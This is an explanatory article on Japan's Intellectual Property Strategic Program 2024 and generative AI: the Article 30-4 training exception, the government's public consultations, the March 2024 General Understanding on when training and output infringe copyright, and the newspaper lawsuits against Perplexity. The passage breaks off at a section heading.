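# Japan's Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2024: generative AI, copyright and the public consultation

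## What is the 2024 Program and what does it say about generative AI?

The Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2024 is the Japanese government's plan for that year on patents, copyright, trademarks and related rights. The Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister, adopted it on 4 June 2024. About five of its roughly 100 pages deal with AI. They set out the government's approach to generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, pictures, sound or video after training on very large amounts of existing material. The government would explain existing copyright law rather than change it, and encourage AI companies and rights holders to settle remaining issues between themselves.

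### The Headquarters and the force of its program

Article 24 of Japan's Basic Act on Intellectual Property established the IP Strategy Headquarters. Its members are the prime minister, all the other cabinet ministers and ten outside experts, and one of its main jobs is to adopt a program every year, according to its *Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2024 (Summary and Progress)* (2024). It still does so, and adopted the *Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2026* (2026) on 12 June 2026. A planning committee of outside experts drafts the text under Toshiya Watanabe, a professor at the University of Tokyo. According to Eiichi Yamamoto's *Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2024* (2024), written from inside the Headquarters' secretariat, the 2024 text also drew on comments from ministries and proposals from users of the intellectual property system.

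The program assigns work within the government, naming the ministry responsible for each measure. It is not a statute, and it gives creators no claim in court and places no duty on AI companies. Because every minister sits on the Headquarters, a ministry cannot easily disown the measures assigned to it, but a measure that requires a ministry to "consider" something commits it to very little.

Sanae Takaichi, then the minister in charge of intellectual property strategy, presented Program 2024 at a 20-minute meeting. The Headquarters' minutes (2024) record only one sentence from Takaichi on generative AI, which said that the government would seek both progress in the technology and proper protection of intellectual property. The members adopted the program unanimously. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida then promised that the government would publish guides for AI businesses and rights holders,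 and asked the ministers to carry out the program quickly.

At the same twenty-minute meeting, they also adopted a new "Cool Japan" strategy for selling Japanese culture abroad. Its target for overseas sales of content such as anime, manga and games is 20 trillion yen in 2033, up from 4.7 trillion in 2022, according to the Headquarters' *Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2024 (Summary)* (2024). So the government was counting on the content industry for growth while choosing to encourage a technology that can imitate that industry's products.

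### What copyright protects, and the exception in Article 30-4

Japan's *Copyright Act* (1970) defines a work as "a creatively produced expression of thoughts or sentiments", so copyright protects expression but not ideas or styles. An illustrator can use copyright to stop someone from copying a particular picture, but not to stop others from drawing in the same style, by hand or with an AI model.

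To train a model, a developer copies and stores a huge number of texts or images, then runs a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model can produce similar material. Without a copyright exception, the developer would need permission for every protected work in the collection.

Article 30-4 of the act is that exception. It allows anyone to use a work without permission, by any method and to the extent necessary, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it, or to let somebody else enjoy them. A person who reads a novel for pleasure enjoys it in this sense; a program that counts how often its words occur does not. The article gives three examples:

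- tests in the development of technology for recording or otherwise using works;
- data analysis, such as extracting and comparing elements from a large number of works;
- computer processing in which no human perceives what the work expresses.

The list is open, so other uses without an enjoyment purpose qualify too. AI training normally falls under data analysis. Under what lawyers call the proviso, the exception does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, given the nature or purpose of the work and the circumstances of the use.

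Legislators added the article in 2018, after a debate about a general copyright exception that began in 2007, and it took effect in 2019. According to *The Flexible Copyright Exception for 'Non-Enjoyment' Purposes*, a paper in *GRUR International*, the exception differs widely from American fair use and covers text and data mining by any means, including for commercial purposes. A company can therefore rely on it to train a model for profit.

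AI was part of the reason for the change. In March 2017 a committee under the Headquarters recommended making it easier to create training data. The Council for Cultural Affairs, which advises the Agency for Cultural Affairs on copyright, took up the recommendation, and the 2018 amendment followed. The committee put off the question of how the law should treat AI output until there were concrete cases to examine. The full text of the *Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2024* (知的財産推進計画2024) includes this history, which partly explains why the Headquarters did not treat Article 30-4 as an unintended result that needed fixing. However, the 2017 committee did its work before generative AI had reached the general public.

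Generating a picture with a trained model, or publishing that picture, is legally separate from training the model. Under the ordinary test for infringement, which applies to generation and publication, the output must be similar to the earlier work and derive from it rather than resemble it by chance (a requirement called reliance). So even if a developer lawfully trains a model on an illustration, a user may infringe by posting a near-copy of it online. The General Understanding of March 2024 addresses the difficult cases, such as a developer who trains a model specifically to reproduce what particular works express.

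Most of the argument about training concerns copyright, and other intellectual property rights matter less at that stage. According to the Headquarters' October 2024 slides, design rights and trademarks do not restrict training, though they can restrict the use of output. However, the law forbids acquiring trade secrets improperly, whatever the purpose.

### From the 2023 program to June 2024

The Headquarters put generative AI on the agenda in its June 2023 program. The government then assigned copyright to a subcommittee of the Council for Cultural Affairs, which produced the non-binding General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan. The Cabinet Office set up a Study Group on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era to look at all intellectual property rights together. The group's Interim Report, which is also non-binding, came out in May 2024.

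Watanabe chaired both the planning committee and the Study Group, whose thirteen members included AI researchers, people from AI companies and the content industry, legal scholars and practising lawyers. The group heard from both sides of the dispute: the music rights society JASRAC, the newspaper publishers' association and the game studio Level-5, and also Microsoft's Japanese subsidiary and AI Picasso, which makes image generators.

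The public had two chances to comment. The Study Group called for opinions in the autumn of 2023. The secretariat then invited proposals for the program itself and received 3,106 submissions, according to its *Results of the Call for Opinions on the Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2024* (2024). The planning committee discussed the draft program in late May, according to its minutes (2024).

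| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 October 2023 | The Study Group meets for the first time |
| 5 October to 5 November 2023 | The Study Group collects opinions from the public |
| 26 February to 27 March 2024 | The secretariat collects opinions on the coming program |
| 15 March 2024 | The Council for Cultural Affairs' subcommittee issues the General Understanding |
| 24 May 2024 | The planning committee discusses the draft program |
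| 28 May 2024 | The Study Group publishes its Interim Report |
| 4 June 2024 | The Headquarters adopts Program 2024 |

The final General Understanding appeared midway through the second call, and the Interim Report appeared only a week before the program that is based on it.

### The section "AI and intellectual property rights"

The Headquarters placed AI in the program's chapter on creating intellectual property, which also covers a tax break on income from patents and AI software. The next chapter, on protection, covers piracy and technology leaks. This placement suggests that the government saw AI primarily as a source of new value.

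Program 2024 says that AI can make information easier to reach, relieve labour shortages and raise productivity. It also says that AI consumes large amounts of content and produces things that people cannot tell from human work, which raises fears of infringement and misuse. As evidence, it cites the United States, where rights holders had sued AI companies and screenwriters and actors had gone on strike in 2023. It concludes that copyright alone is too narrow a frame because models now handle text, images and video together.

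The Program also accepted that intellectual property law could not resolve every complaint. Some of what people want to protect, such as a voice or the labour behind a body of work, is not clearly covered by any of these laws. The Program therefore adopted the Interim Report's approach of combining law with technology, such as filters that block infringing output, and contracts, such as paid licences for training data.

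The official summary reduces all this to two directions for future work:

- **Voluntary action.** Developers, providers, users and rights holders should act on their own initiative and combine the three means.
- **Clarification.** The government should go on explaining how each intellectual property law applies to generative AI.

*"Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2024" approved* (2024), a news item from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, describes the stated goal in English as an "ecosystem" in which AI progress and the protection of rights are "compatible". This wording does not specify who should give way when the two conflict.

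The Program sets out six measures. On copyright, the Agency for Cultural Affairs is to explain the law to the public in plain terms, using the General Understanding. It is also to collect examples of good practice, share them with the people concerned, and consider further clarification where necessary.

The program has a separate measure on voices and faces, which goes further than the others. The industry ministry, the Agency for Cultural Affairs, the Patent Office, the Ministry of Justice and the Consumer Affairs Agency are to work out how the Unfair Competition Prevention Act applies when AI uses or generates the likeness or voice of an actor or voice actor, consider a review if necessary, and clarify how other laws apply. A Yomiuri Shimbun story on the draft, which the Borneo Bulletin ran as *Japanese government drafts IP plan*, described such voices as unprotected under the current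 act. The Headquarters' slides more cautiously describe the protection that intellectual property laws give a voice as limited. They also mention the right of publicity, which Japanese courts developed against exploiting a person's power to attract customers.

The Cabinet Office, the industry ministry, the communications ministry and the Agency for Cultural Affairs are responsible for publicizing the Interim Report's findings on how each law applies to AI, along with the report's suggestions for developers, providers, users and rights holders.

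The Agency for Cultural Affairs and the industry ministry are also to bring AI companies and rights holders together to discuss how generative AI works, what licences for AI training exist, and which websites carry pirated copies. Piracy is included because an author who controls access to the official edition, or wants to charge for it, has little bargaining power if the same book is free on a pirate site. The Agency had already started a network of AI companies and rights holders in April 2024, two months before the Headquarters adopted the program.

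The Patent Office is to keep studying how AI affects patents and designs. For now, only a human counts as an inventor.

All six AI measures are labelled "short and medium term" and none has a date, so nobody could later point to a missed deadline. The Headquarters did set dates elsewhere in the document. For example, it wanted a national strategy on technical standards by spring 2025, and the tax break was to start in April 2025.

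Neither the six measures nor the program's passages on piracy, digital archives and creators' contracts propose a change to the Copyright Act. The possible review concerning voices is the closest the AI section comes to new legislation, and it concerns a different act. The ministries' written statements at the June meeting were consistent with this. Kozuki, for the industry ministry, promised to revise the intellectual property system as the times required, but that ministry does not administer copyright. Imaeda, for the education ministry, whose Agency for Cultural Affairs administers copyright, promised to publicize the General Understanding on AI and copyright in an accessible form.

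## What did the public tell the government?

Many respondents to the government's calls for opinions wanted more than a plain explanation of existing law. Some wanted AI developers to have to get permission before training a model on anyone's work. Others thought the law was fine and its critics had misunderstood it. Three government bodies asked for opinions within six months, and their calls are easy to mix up.

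| Who asked | When | About what | Opinions received |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Study Group | 5 October to 5 November 2023 | AI and all intellectual property rights | More than 1,100 |
| The Agency for Cultural Affairs | 23 January to 12 February 2024 | The draft General Understanding | About 25,000, according to a respondent to the next call |
| The Headquarters | 26 February to 27 March 2024 | The whole of Program 2024 | 3,106 |

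An official gave the first figure, without an exact count, at the Study Group's meeting on 11 December 2023. The second comes from a respondent to the Headquarters' call, who cited the figure to show how much people cared about copyright. The third is the Headquarters' own count.

The Headquarters' call was the only one of the three that was not specifically about AI or copyright. It asked what the government should revise in or add to the 2023 program, so people could have written about other topics, such as patent courts or plant varieties. About nine in ten submissions still concerned AI.

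### What the count of 3,106 can show

According to the Headquarters' one-page summary, officials counted each of the 3,106 submissions separately, even if the same person had sent several. If they could not tell whether a sender was an organisation, they counted the sender as an individual. The total includes submissions from 37 companies and other organisations, some of which may have sent more than one.

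Officials did not say how many individuals sent opinions. That number can be much smaller than the number of opinions. In a later consultation on AI policy, which ran from December 2024 to January 2025, the Cabinet Office counted 4,217 opinions from 1,868 individuals, an average of more than two each.

The Headquarters merged and shortened similar opinions from individuals, then published the results as 71 numbered entries. About 90% of all submissions were about AI, but only about 40 of the 71 entries mention it, so officials must have merged the AI opinions much more heavily than the rest. In No. 16, the writer opposes AI training and use without permission and does not want AI to learn from their own work. That two-sentence entry could represent one person or hundreds.

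Readers cannot tell from these entries how many people held each view. Even a full tally would not measure public opinion, because respondents chose themselves and people who were angry or worried about AI had the most reason to write. Officials also did not check factual claims. Entry No. 10 includes the claim, without a source, that more than half of the works used for machine learning came from pirate sites. The entries are still good evidence of what people asked for and why.

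### Consent, disclosure and payment

The most far-reaching demand was for consent. One respondent (No. 15) wanted developers to need the copyright owner's permission for training, and wanted the authorities to have models scrapped if they were trained without it. The respondent argued that human artists also learn by imitation, but a model takes in more works than a person could study in a lifetime, and the people who made them get nothing in return. Another (No. 9) would accept generative AI, within narrow limits, if developers used only permitted data, did not damage the income or reputation of those who supplied it, and let people inspect the data when something went wrong.

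In submission No. 21, the writer challenged the legal basis for training AI, arguing that Article 30-4 covers research and development but not products for the public. The writer wanted a debate about whether generative AI was legal at all, and prompt legislation, for example to limit the data analysis exception to non-profit technical research or to works whose authors had expressly allowed training.

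Several respondents asked for disclosure of training data because they doubted that creators could use the rights they already had. An illustrator who sues over a picture made with AI has to show that it relied on their work, and No. 12 pointed out that this is practically impossible when nobody outside the company knows what the model was trained on. No. 37 therefore proposed a legal duty to disclose training data, which would also reveal pirated material. This is one of the stronger arguments in the collection because it applies even if one accepts the government's reading of the law.

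On payment, No. 42 contrasted Japan with countries that were starting to let copyright owners refuse the use of their pictures in training data. The writer expected that if Japan did nothing, AI companies at home and abroad would take Japanese pictures for free while foreign artists were protected, and wanted a law letting copyright owners demand payment. No. 35 suggested a scheme modelled on the artist's resale right, which gives artists a share when their work is resold. Nos. 25 and 67 proposed a "data income" system, in which members of the public would register data for AI training, on the grounds that the quality and quantity of data determine how well AI performs.

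Respondents to the Study Group's earlier call had already disagreed about payment. Some said that a developer who trains on practically the whole internet owes something to society as a whole, and can meet that obligation by making the model available to everyone. Others argued that, with billions of items in the training data, even one yen per person would add up to an enormous sum. Some creators rejected payment altogether because they did not regard their pictures as something that could be turned into money, so a payment scheme would not have satisfied them.

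### Voices, opting out and a helpline

In No. 7, a respondent asked the government to consider voices, saying that people were using AI to impersonate voice actors and that it was unclear which law applied. The respondent mentioned two possible legal approaches, the right of publicity and a rule against unfair competition like South Korea's, and asked the Headquarters to widen its heading "Generative AI and copyright" to cover voices. No. 53 described people who harass creators by mass-producing imitations of their voice or drawing style.

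Comment No. 19 made the most practical proposals. The writer argued that people would keep finding ways around filters on a model's input and output, so the government should support technology that lets creators keep their works out of the training data. For this to work, developers would have to record whose pictures they used, and that record would also be needed before any money could be shared out. The writer also wanted a helpline for victims of AI misuse, because existing law already covered many cases but people did not know where to turn. The writer thought the government should advertise the helpline as widely as the anti-piracy commercial that Japanese cinemas show before films.

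Many of these requests reflected a fear that people would stop creating, or at least stop showing their work. No. 27 reported that some artists were already holding back their pictures because of AI training. No. 36, from a self-employed illustrator, said that pay had barely risen while clients expected ever more polished work, and that AI was making this worse. No. 14 argued that much of Japan's comic and animation culture depends on amateurs, and that a system that only compensates lost income would do little for them.

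### Those who defended the law

Four entries (Nos. 13, 17, 22 and 70) took the other side or mainly raised concerns about misinformation. No. 17 credited Japan's relaxed approach to copyright with the country's rich culture of fan works, which borrow characters from existing comics and games. The writer accused artists of enjoying that freedom while demanding stricter rules for AI than for humans, and of spreading false rumours instead of suing the users who broke the law. But the writer also wanted the government to help older forms of art survive, for example through contests for hand-drawn illustrations.

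Comment No. 13 came from someone who was not a creator and found the language of AI's opponents on social media rough and their facts doubtful. In No. 22, the respondent complained that people claimed rights they did not legally have and then stirred up others against companies that were using AI legally. This respondent wanted the government to publicize the General Understanding before doing anything else. The respondent in No. 70 asked for simple criteria for what is allowed and for firmer action against online abuse.

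Critics and defenders both wanted the government to be clearer about whether the current models were legal. The critics wanted to know whether it considered them legal (No. 11 asked it to say so openly), and the defenders wanted it to say more forcefully that they were.

### What the organisations wanted

The 37 organisations on the Headquarters' list include JASRAC, three publishers' associations that wrote jointly, the publisher Kadokawa and the Japan Actors Union, along with SoftBank, the AI Governance Association and the electronics industry association JEITA. The list also includes makers of generic drugs, the car industry and a council for fusion energy. Organisations tended to raise more issues than individuals did. The Japan Intellectual Property Association's 22-page submission opens with a tax break for innovation. The submission from the performers' rights centre CPRA contains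 five requests. The first is for performers to have rights when somebody plays their recordings in public, and the third is for a study of what rights would suit AI's use of performances.

The music industry made its sharpest objection to Article 30-4 before this call opened. On 25 January 2024, JASRAC and eight other music organisations announced a joint council on AI. According to the volunteer-edited site atwiki, they complained in their statement that Article 30-4 gives rights holders no say when a company uses their works to develop a commercial model, and warned that large quantities of cheap AI music could displace the people whose music the models were trained on.

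In *Opinion on the Draft "Approach to AI and Copyright"* (2024), the Recording Industry Association of Japan argued that legislators accepted the exception in 2018 because they thought it covered uses with little effect on the market for the works. They had not considered a technology that learns from songs and then produces competing ones at great speed. The association asked the Agency for Cultural Affairs to interpret the exception in a way that would spare rights holders this unforeseen harm. The argument is serious because the exception's justification depends on the expectation that it would do little harm.

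The technology industry liked the Agency's basic approach. JEITA, in *Opinion on the Draft Approach to AI and Copyright* (2024), welcomed an interpretation that kept the existing law in place. It also asked for clarification, starting with a title that made clear the document was mostly about generative AI. BSA (2024), which represents business software makers, said it had long supported effective copyright protection and gave examples of uses of AI in film effects, sound and car design.

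JEITA was less satisfied six weeks later, after the subcommittee had finished the General Understanding. Its submission to the Headquarters praised the attempt but criticized the subcommittee for ending its discussion quickly, without involving the right stakeholders enough. Artists also complained that the government had not listened properly.

Not all owners of valuable characters wanted limits on training. Akihiro Hino, the head of the game studio Level-5 and creator of *Yo-kai Watch*, told the Study Group's December 2023 meeting that AI could not invent good new characters without learning from Doraemon, Pikachu and Level-5's own Jibanyan. He said that any rules should apply to what people publish, and that restricting training would only ensure that the most powerful model was an illegal one. Level-5 used AI mainly for ideas and drafts, and had people redraw anything the studio released.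 One member of the Study Group said that his presentation was much more positive than the earlier ones.

### Did any of it change policy?

The best evidence that public comments influenced the government comes from the 2023 call. Respondents complained that users could further train a model on one artist's pictures and then imitate that artist's style. Some wanted the Unfair Competition Prevention Act to protect style, and others wanted people to have a right in their own voice. At the December meeting, officials presented a paper on the issues for the Study Group's further work. According to the paper, the group would take account of the points raised in the call and examine matters such as the protection of style, voice and effort.

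Not all the experts on the group were persuaded by what they had heard. Okumura warned that the law had left style and effort unprotected for good reasons, and that protecting them could do great damage. Ueno observed that some respondents wanted to amend the Copyright Act because of problems unrelated to copyright. Tamura had found that people who ask for protection of "style" often want protection against copying that courts already treat as infringement, and that they do not necessarily want more once they see concrete examples. Fukui was more open to change, arguing that the line between an unprotected idea and a protected expression had never been fixed, and could move now that AI imitated styles so quickly and in such volume.

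Of the issues the public raised, the protection of voices made the most progress. Ueno doubted that the courts' test for the right of publicity gave enough protection and wanted a debate about legislation. Program 2024 eventually assigned five government bodies to work on protecting voices and likenesses. The 2023 respondents can take some credit for that, but the nine music organisations had also demanded a simple remedy against deepfakes of artists.

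An effect of the 2024 call is much harder to find. Officials summarized the AI submissions for the planning committee as two opinions. The first was that the government should keep studying the issue so that it could legislate quickly if necessary. The second was that it should explain its conclusions clearly, so that users would not be too scared to use AI and rights holders would worry less. The summary did not mention consent, disclosure or payment. Even the first of these mild opinions went further than the program, in which the government promised only to consider more clarification on copyright.

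On 26 April, a month after the call closed, the secretariat presented a draft of nearly 90 pages to the planning committee. According to the minutes of a meeting on 24 May, an official went through the main changes since the April draft and attributed them to committee members and to talks between ministries, without mentioning the public's opinions. Submissions could still have influenced the draft before 26 April, while officials were writing it.

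Some of the program matches what respondents asked for, but this is weak evidence that the consultation influenced it. Respondent No. 7 wanted a broader heading than "Generative AI and copyright", and the 2024 section is called "AI and intellectual property rights", but the Study Group had been working on all intellectual property rights since October 2023. The promise to explain copyright law in plain terms matches requests from Nos. 13, 22 and 70, but the Agency was already doing so at seminars in 2023. In *Comments for the First Planning Committee Meeting*, committee member Shunsuke Muramatsu of Sony Music had also asked for clear guidelines on how far Article 30-4 reaches.

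The government was most willing to grant the request for clarity, but it did not satisfy the industry even on this point. In December 2024, when the Headquarters was preparing the next program, JEITA acknowledged some progress in its *Opinion on the Intellectual Property Strategic Program 2025* (2024) but said that quite a few points of interpretation were still unsettled. It gave the example of a developer who avoids pirate sites but still ends up training on infringing copies.

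## When does AI training or AI output need permission?

In Japan, a developer can normally train a model on other people's works without permission. The developer needs permission if they want the model to reproduce what those works express, or if the training would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Publishing or selling the model's output requires permission if the output resembles an existing work closely enough and derives from it. These are the main conclusions of the General Understanding of 15 March 2024.

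The subcommittee that wrote it had thirteen members: legal scholars, practising lawyers and a judge from the intellectual property division of the Tokyo District Court. They stated on the cover that the document is not legally binding and does not assess any particular AI system. Interpreting copyright law is a job for the courts, but there were hardly any judgments on generative AI. The experts were to address people's concerns without waiting for more, according to the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*. Tatsuhiro Ueno, a Waseda University professor who sat on the subcommittee, writes in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*, his English account of its debates, that even at the final stage officials suggested keeping the word "draft" in the title.

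### Training with an enjoyment purpose

The subcommittee did not think that copying a huge number of works is enough by itself to take a developer outside Article 30-4, because machine learning needs that many. But Article 30-4 does not apply when someone copies a work for several purposes and any one of them is enjoyment.

The enjoyment purpose has to concern the works the developer copies. A developer has this purpose if they want the model to output creative expression from the training works. The subcommittee gave the example of deliberate overfitting, or training a model so closely on certain material that it reproduces that material. A developer who only wants to enjoy the model's new pictures does not have this purpose.

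Additional training on a few works by one creator is harder to judge. Suppose a seller downloads 50 pictures from an illustrator's website, trains an existing image model further on them, and sells the new model's pictures. If the seller only wants the illustrator's style, such as soft colours and thin outlines, Article 30-4 covers the copying, because copyright does not protect style. However, the subcommittee pointed out that one person's works may share creative expression as well as style. For example, most of the 50 pictures might show the same cat, with distinctive markings and a striped scarf. A seller who trains the model to draw that cat has an enjoyment purpose and needs the illustrator's permission to copy the pictures.

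A court would consider the circumstances as well as the developer's own account. If the model sometimes produces near-copies, that does not normally prove what the developer intended during training, but near-copies can count as evidence if they occur "remarkably" often. Ueno had the word "remarkably" added because developers might otherwise have felt obliged to prevent similarity that was merely frequent. Near-copies that users produce on purpose do not count against the developer.

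The legal scholar Yasuyuki Echi rejects this whole approach. He argues that data analysis can never have an enjoyment purpose, because the article itself lists it as an example of non-enjoyment. Ueno finds the subcommittee's reading understandable because in 2018 parliament passed a separate provision, Article 47-5, for analysis that leads to limited output of the original works.

### Harm to the copyright owner

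Under the proviso, a developer may need permission even if it has no enjoyment purpose. The subcommittee's test was whether the use competes with the copyright owner's market for the work or blocks a future way of selling it.

The least controversial example is a database sold for computer analysis, because the seller loses sales if AI developers can copy it for free. The same may apply if a publisher sells such data through a software interface and a developer takes it from the publisher's public web pages instead. The subcommittee extended this reasoning to databases that are not yet on sale. If a website blocks AI crawlers or requires a password, and the owner's past business suggests that it will sell a database, a developer who gets around these barriers may lose the exception. The owner's objection to training does not remove the exception by itself. A comment on the draft, posted on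 a Meiji University website, criticized this reasoning for going too far into hypothetical disputes.

According to Ueno, a developer who breaks this rule infringes the copyright in the database, not in the individual articles or pictures. The database must be creative in its selection or arrangement, and the developer must have copied enough to reproduce that creativity. The rule does not help an illustrator who has 50 pictures on an open website and no database for sale.

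The illustrator may be more worried about clients who buy cheap imitations. Most of the subcommittee thought that competition from pictures that share only a creator's style was not a harm that copyright law recognises. "A certain number" of members thought the proviso could apply if AI output displaced demand for a particular creator's work. Ueno writes that this is the only minority view the subcommittee recorded in the main text rather than in a footnote.

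Ueno agrees with the majority. He argues that programmers may study a rival's software and reuse its unprotected ideas, even if the rival loses money. He also fears that the minority's reading would discourage people from developing specialised models. But the software analogy does not fully answer the minority, who were concerned about imitation on a scale that replaces the original creator.

### Does the exception cover commercial models?

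One respondent to the 2024 consultation argued that Article 30-4 covers research and development but not products for the public. The article's wording gives little support for this reading. Its examples include technology tests and data analysis, and it sets no condition on who does the analysis or why. The subcommittee discussed AI businesses throughout and never suggested that selling a model made its training unlawful. Japan's original data analysis exception dates from 2009. Ueno describes it as the first in the world and finds no limit on the purposes it covers.

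Ueno is not neutral. He calls Japan a "paradise for machine learning" and has urged people to use the exception since 2016. But the wording clearly supports him on this point.

The proviso gives critics a better argument. The record industry had already argued that legislators did not foresee models that compete with the works they are trained on. Echi and another scholar, Toshiya Kaneko, argue that training aimed at one creator can damage future sales of that creator's works and may therefore fall under the proviso.

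Ueno replies that the law before 2018 excluded only databases made for analysis, and that a parliamentary committee resolved in 2018 that uses already exempt should stay exempt. A critic could answer that the resolution is not part of the statute, and that the statute's wording is not limited to databases. The subcommittee explained the proviso partly as a safeguard against new uses that were not yet foreseeable, and generative AI may well be one. It also wrote that cases other than its database examples could qualify. So the exception covers commercial models, but a court could still find that a particular model's training does too much harm.

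### Pirated copies

British, EU and Singaporean law require lawful access to the material for this kind of analysis. Yo Ota and Masaya Sasaki of the law firm Nishimura & Asahi write in *Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi Sue Perplexity* (2025) that Japanese law has no such requirement. They read Article 30-4 as covering even works from an obviously illegal site. They contrast this with the American case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which the judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that downloading more than seven million books from pirate sites to build a permanent library was not.

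The General Understanding calls on developers to avoid sites they know to be pirate sites. The main legal risk it describes for developers who knowingly use them is that a court is more likely to hold them responsible if their model produces infringing output. This gives authors little protection if the model never reproduces their work. One opinion in a footnote went further and treated knowing use of pirated copies as a reason to apply the proviso.

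### Answers from retrieved documents, and the suits against Perplexity

In retrieval-augmented generation, an AI service searches for documents when a user asks a question, and a model writes an answer from them. The operator often copies the documents into a database beforehand. Article 30-4 covers this copying if the operator does not intend the answers to contain creative expression from the documents. An answer that takes only facts from a news story is therefore not a problem.

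An operator who intends to output some of a work's expression has to rely on Article 47-5. It allows people who provide the results of computerized searches or analysis to make "minor use" of works that are already available to the public. Whether a use is minor depends on factors such as the share of the work used, the amount, and how precisely the service displays it. The use must also be incidental to the search or analysis, so Article 47-5 does not cover a service that mainly supplies the text itself. Ueno gives the example of a plagiarism checker that shows matching passages along with its findings. An AI answer that repeated most of an article in recognisable wording would probably not qualify.

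Three newspaper companies are testing these limits in a lawsuit against Perplexity, an American company, in the Tokyo District Court. Perplexity's service answers questions with summaries of web pages, so readers have less reason to visit the original sites.

- **Yomiuri** sued on copyright grounds in August 2025 and also claims compensation for lost advertising income. It wants Perplexity to stop copying its articles and pay 2.168 billion yen, a sum based on 16,500 yen for each of 119,467 articles, Ota and Sasaki report.
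- **Nikkei and Asahi** sued jointly later that month and want 2.2 billion yen each. They allege that Perplexity ignored their instructions to crawlers and used articles that Nikkei reserves for paying subscribers. They also say that it gave false information under their names, which they call unfair competition, and they could win on that point even if they lost on copyright.

Perplexity disputes the claims, and the cases were still pending in May 2026, according to the OECD's *Japanese Newspapers Sue Perplexity AI for Unauthorized Article Use* (2026). Since the newspapers mainly object to Perplexity copying their articles to produce answers, a judgment may do little to clarify when training needs permission.

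### When output infringes copyright

Similarity, one of the two requirements for infringement, means that people can directly perceive the essential expressive features of the earlier work in the new one. The seller's pictures do not infringe if they share only the illustrator's colours and outlines, but a picture with the recognisable cat in its striped scarf probably infringes.

Reliance is more difficult, because users may never have seen the works on which a model was trained. In 2017, experts advising the IP Strategy Headquarters had disagreed about it, as Ueno recounts. Some feared that people would use AI to disguise copying, while others thought that a model which retained only abstract ideas did not rely on anyone's expression. The subcommittee distinguished three situations:

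- If the user knew the earlier work, there is reliance. Uploading the work, or typing its title or a character's name, is evidence of knowledge.
- If the user did not know it but the training data included it, a court will normally presume reliance.
- If neither is true, the resemblance is a coincidence and does not infringe.

A user can rebut the presumption by showing that the work was not in the training data. The subcommittee also accepted, in principle, evidence that filters or the system's design prevent the model from reproducing works it was trained on. This defence seems weak in practice, since a case would reach court only if the system had produced a similar picture. In a footnote, the subcommittee recorded the view that such measures should affect only whether the user was negligent.

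Respondents to the consultation worried that illustrators could not prove what was in a company's training data. According to the General Understanding, illustrators do not always have to prove this. A court can infer reliance if the user had a chance to see the work or the two works are very similar. The seller chose the illustrator's 50 pictures, so can hardly deny knowing them. A court can also sometimes order a developer to disclose its data.

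Someone who generates a near-copy of a picture at home for private enjoyment needs no permission, but selling or posting it goes beyond the private-use exception.

The Osaka District Court convicted a man who colourized classic black-and-white films without permission and sold pirated DVDs of them. It gave him a suspended sentence of eighteen months in prison and a fine of 500,000 yen. CODA's *Copyright Infringement Selling of Pirated DVDs of Classic Black-and-White Films Found Guilty* describes this as Japan's first criminal conviction for copyright infringement involving AI. The court did not have to resolve the hard questions about similarity and training data, because he was selling copies of entire films.

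### Who is liable, and what a court can order

When AI output infringes copyright, the person who used the AI is normally the infringer. A developer or provider is more likely to be liable too if the system often produces infringing output, or if the company knows that this is likely and does nothing to prevent it. Effective safeguards make the company less likely to be liable, even if a user deliberately gets a near-copy out of the system.

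In the example, the seller trained the model and used it. The company behind the original image model would probably not be liable if the near-copies resulted from the seller's additional training. If the seller let customers use the new model online, knowing that it kept generating the illustrator's cat, the seller could also be liable for the pictures they made.

The illustrator can ask a court to stop the infringing sales and have the pictures destroyed, whether or not the seller was at fault. Damages require intent or negligence, and criminal punishment requires intent. Even a user who infringed innocently may have to pay the equivalent of a reasonable licence fee.

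The subcommittee thought courts would rarely order anyone to destroy a model, because a model is usually not a copy of its training works and can also produce pictures that do not resemble them. But a model that is very likely to produce near-copies of those works may itself legally count as a copy. If the seller trained a model specifically to reproduce the cat, a court might order that model destroyed.

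### When copyright protects AI output

An AI system cannot be an author under Japanese law, but its user can be. This depends on how much the user contributed creatively:

- Detailed instructions help if they describe specific creative expression, but a long list of ideas does not.
- Many attempts count for nothing by themselves, though revising the instructions after looking at each result can amount to creative work.
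- Choosing one picture from many is not enough.
- If a person edits the output creatively, copyright normally protects the edited parts.

No Japanese court case on the protection of AI output had been reported when Yoshiyuki Tamura wrote *Copyright Law Issues Surrounding Generative AI* (2025). The closest precedent he cites is a 1984 Kochi District Court case about a breed of long-tailed cockerel. The court remarked that a breeder who produces a bird with a beautiful tail has not created a copyrighted work.

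In November 2025 police in Chiba referred a 27-year-old man to prosecutors for allegedly using someone else's AI-generated image on a book cover without permission. That person had made the image with the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2024, according to Automaton's *Japan’s legal experts think AI-generated images can qualify as copyrighted works*. The police treated the image as a protected work, which Japanese media described as a first. A court could still disagree.

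If the seller had typed only "a cat in the rain", competitors could probably copy the picture without infringing any copyright held by the seller. They would still have to respect the illustrator's rights in the original cat.

### The Agency's checklist

On 31 July 2024 the Agency for Cultural Affairs turned the subcommittee's conclusions into practical advice in its Checklist and Guidance on AI and Copyright. It recommends that developers record where their training data came from, and that users save their prompts and search for similar works before publishing output. It also explains to rights holders how to prove infringement and where to get free advice from a lawyer. Neither following every step nor missing one automatically determines whether someone is liable.

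Ueno warns that the Agency could mislead creators when it tells them they can legally prevent unauthorised training on their works by selling a dataset that includes them. Under the General Understanding, a developer who copied the works anyway might infringe the copyright in the dataset, but an illustrator, for example, could not use the copyright in the pictures to stop the training.

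## How can creators refuse training or be paid for it?

Creators in Japan have no general right to refuse AI training or to be paid for it. Where Article 30-4 applies, they can make their work harder to collect, or persuade a developer to pay for work it could legally copy for free. In its Interim Report of May 2024, the Study Group concluded that law, technology and contracts each have limits and must support one another. The government based Program 2024 on this conclusion. In August 2026 it added a voluntary code on transparency, but it has not made consent or payment compulsory.

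### How law, technology and contracts fit together

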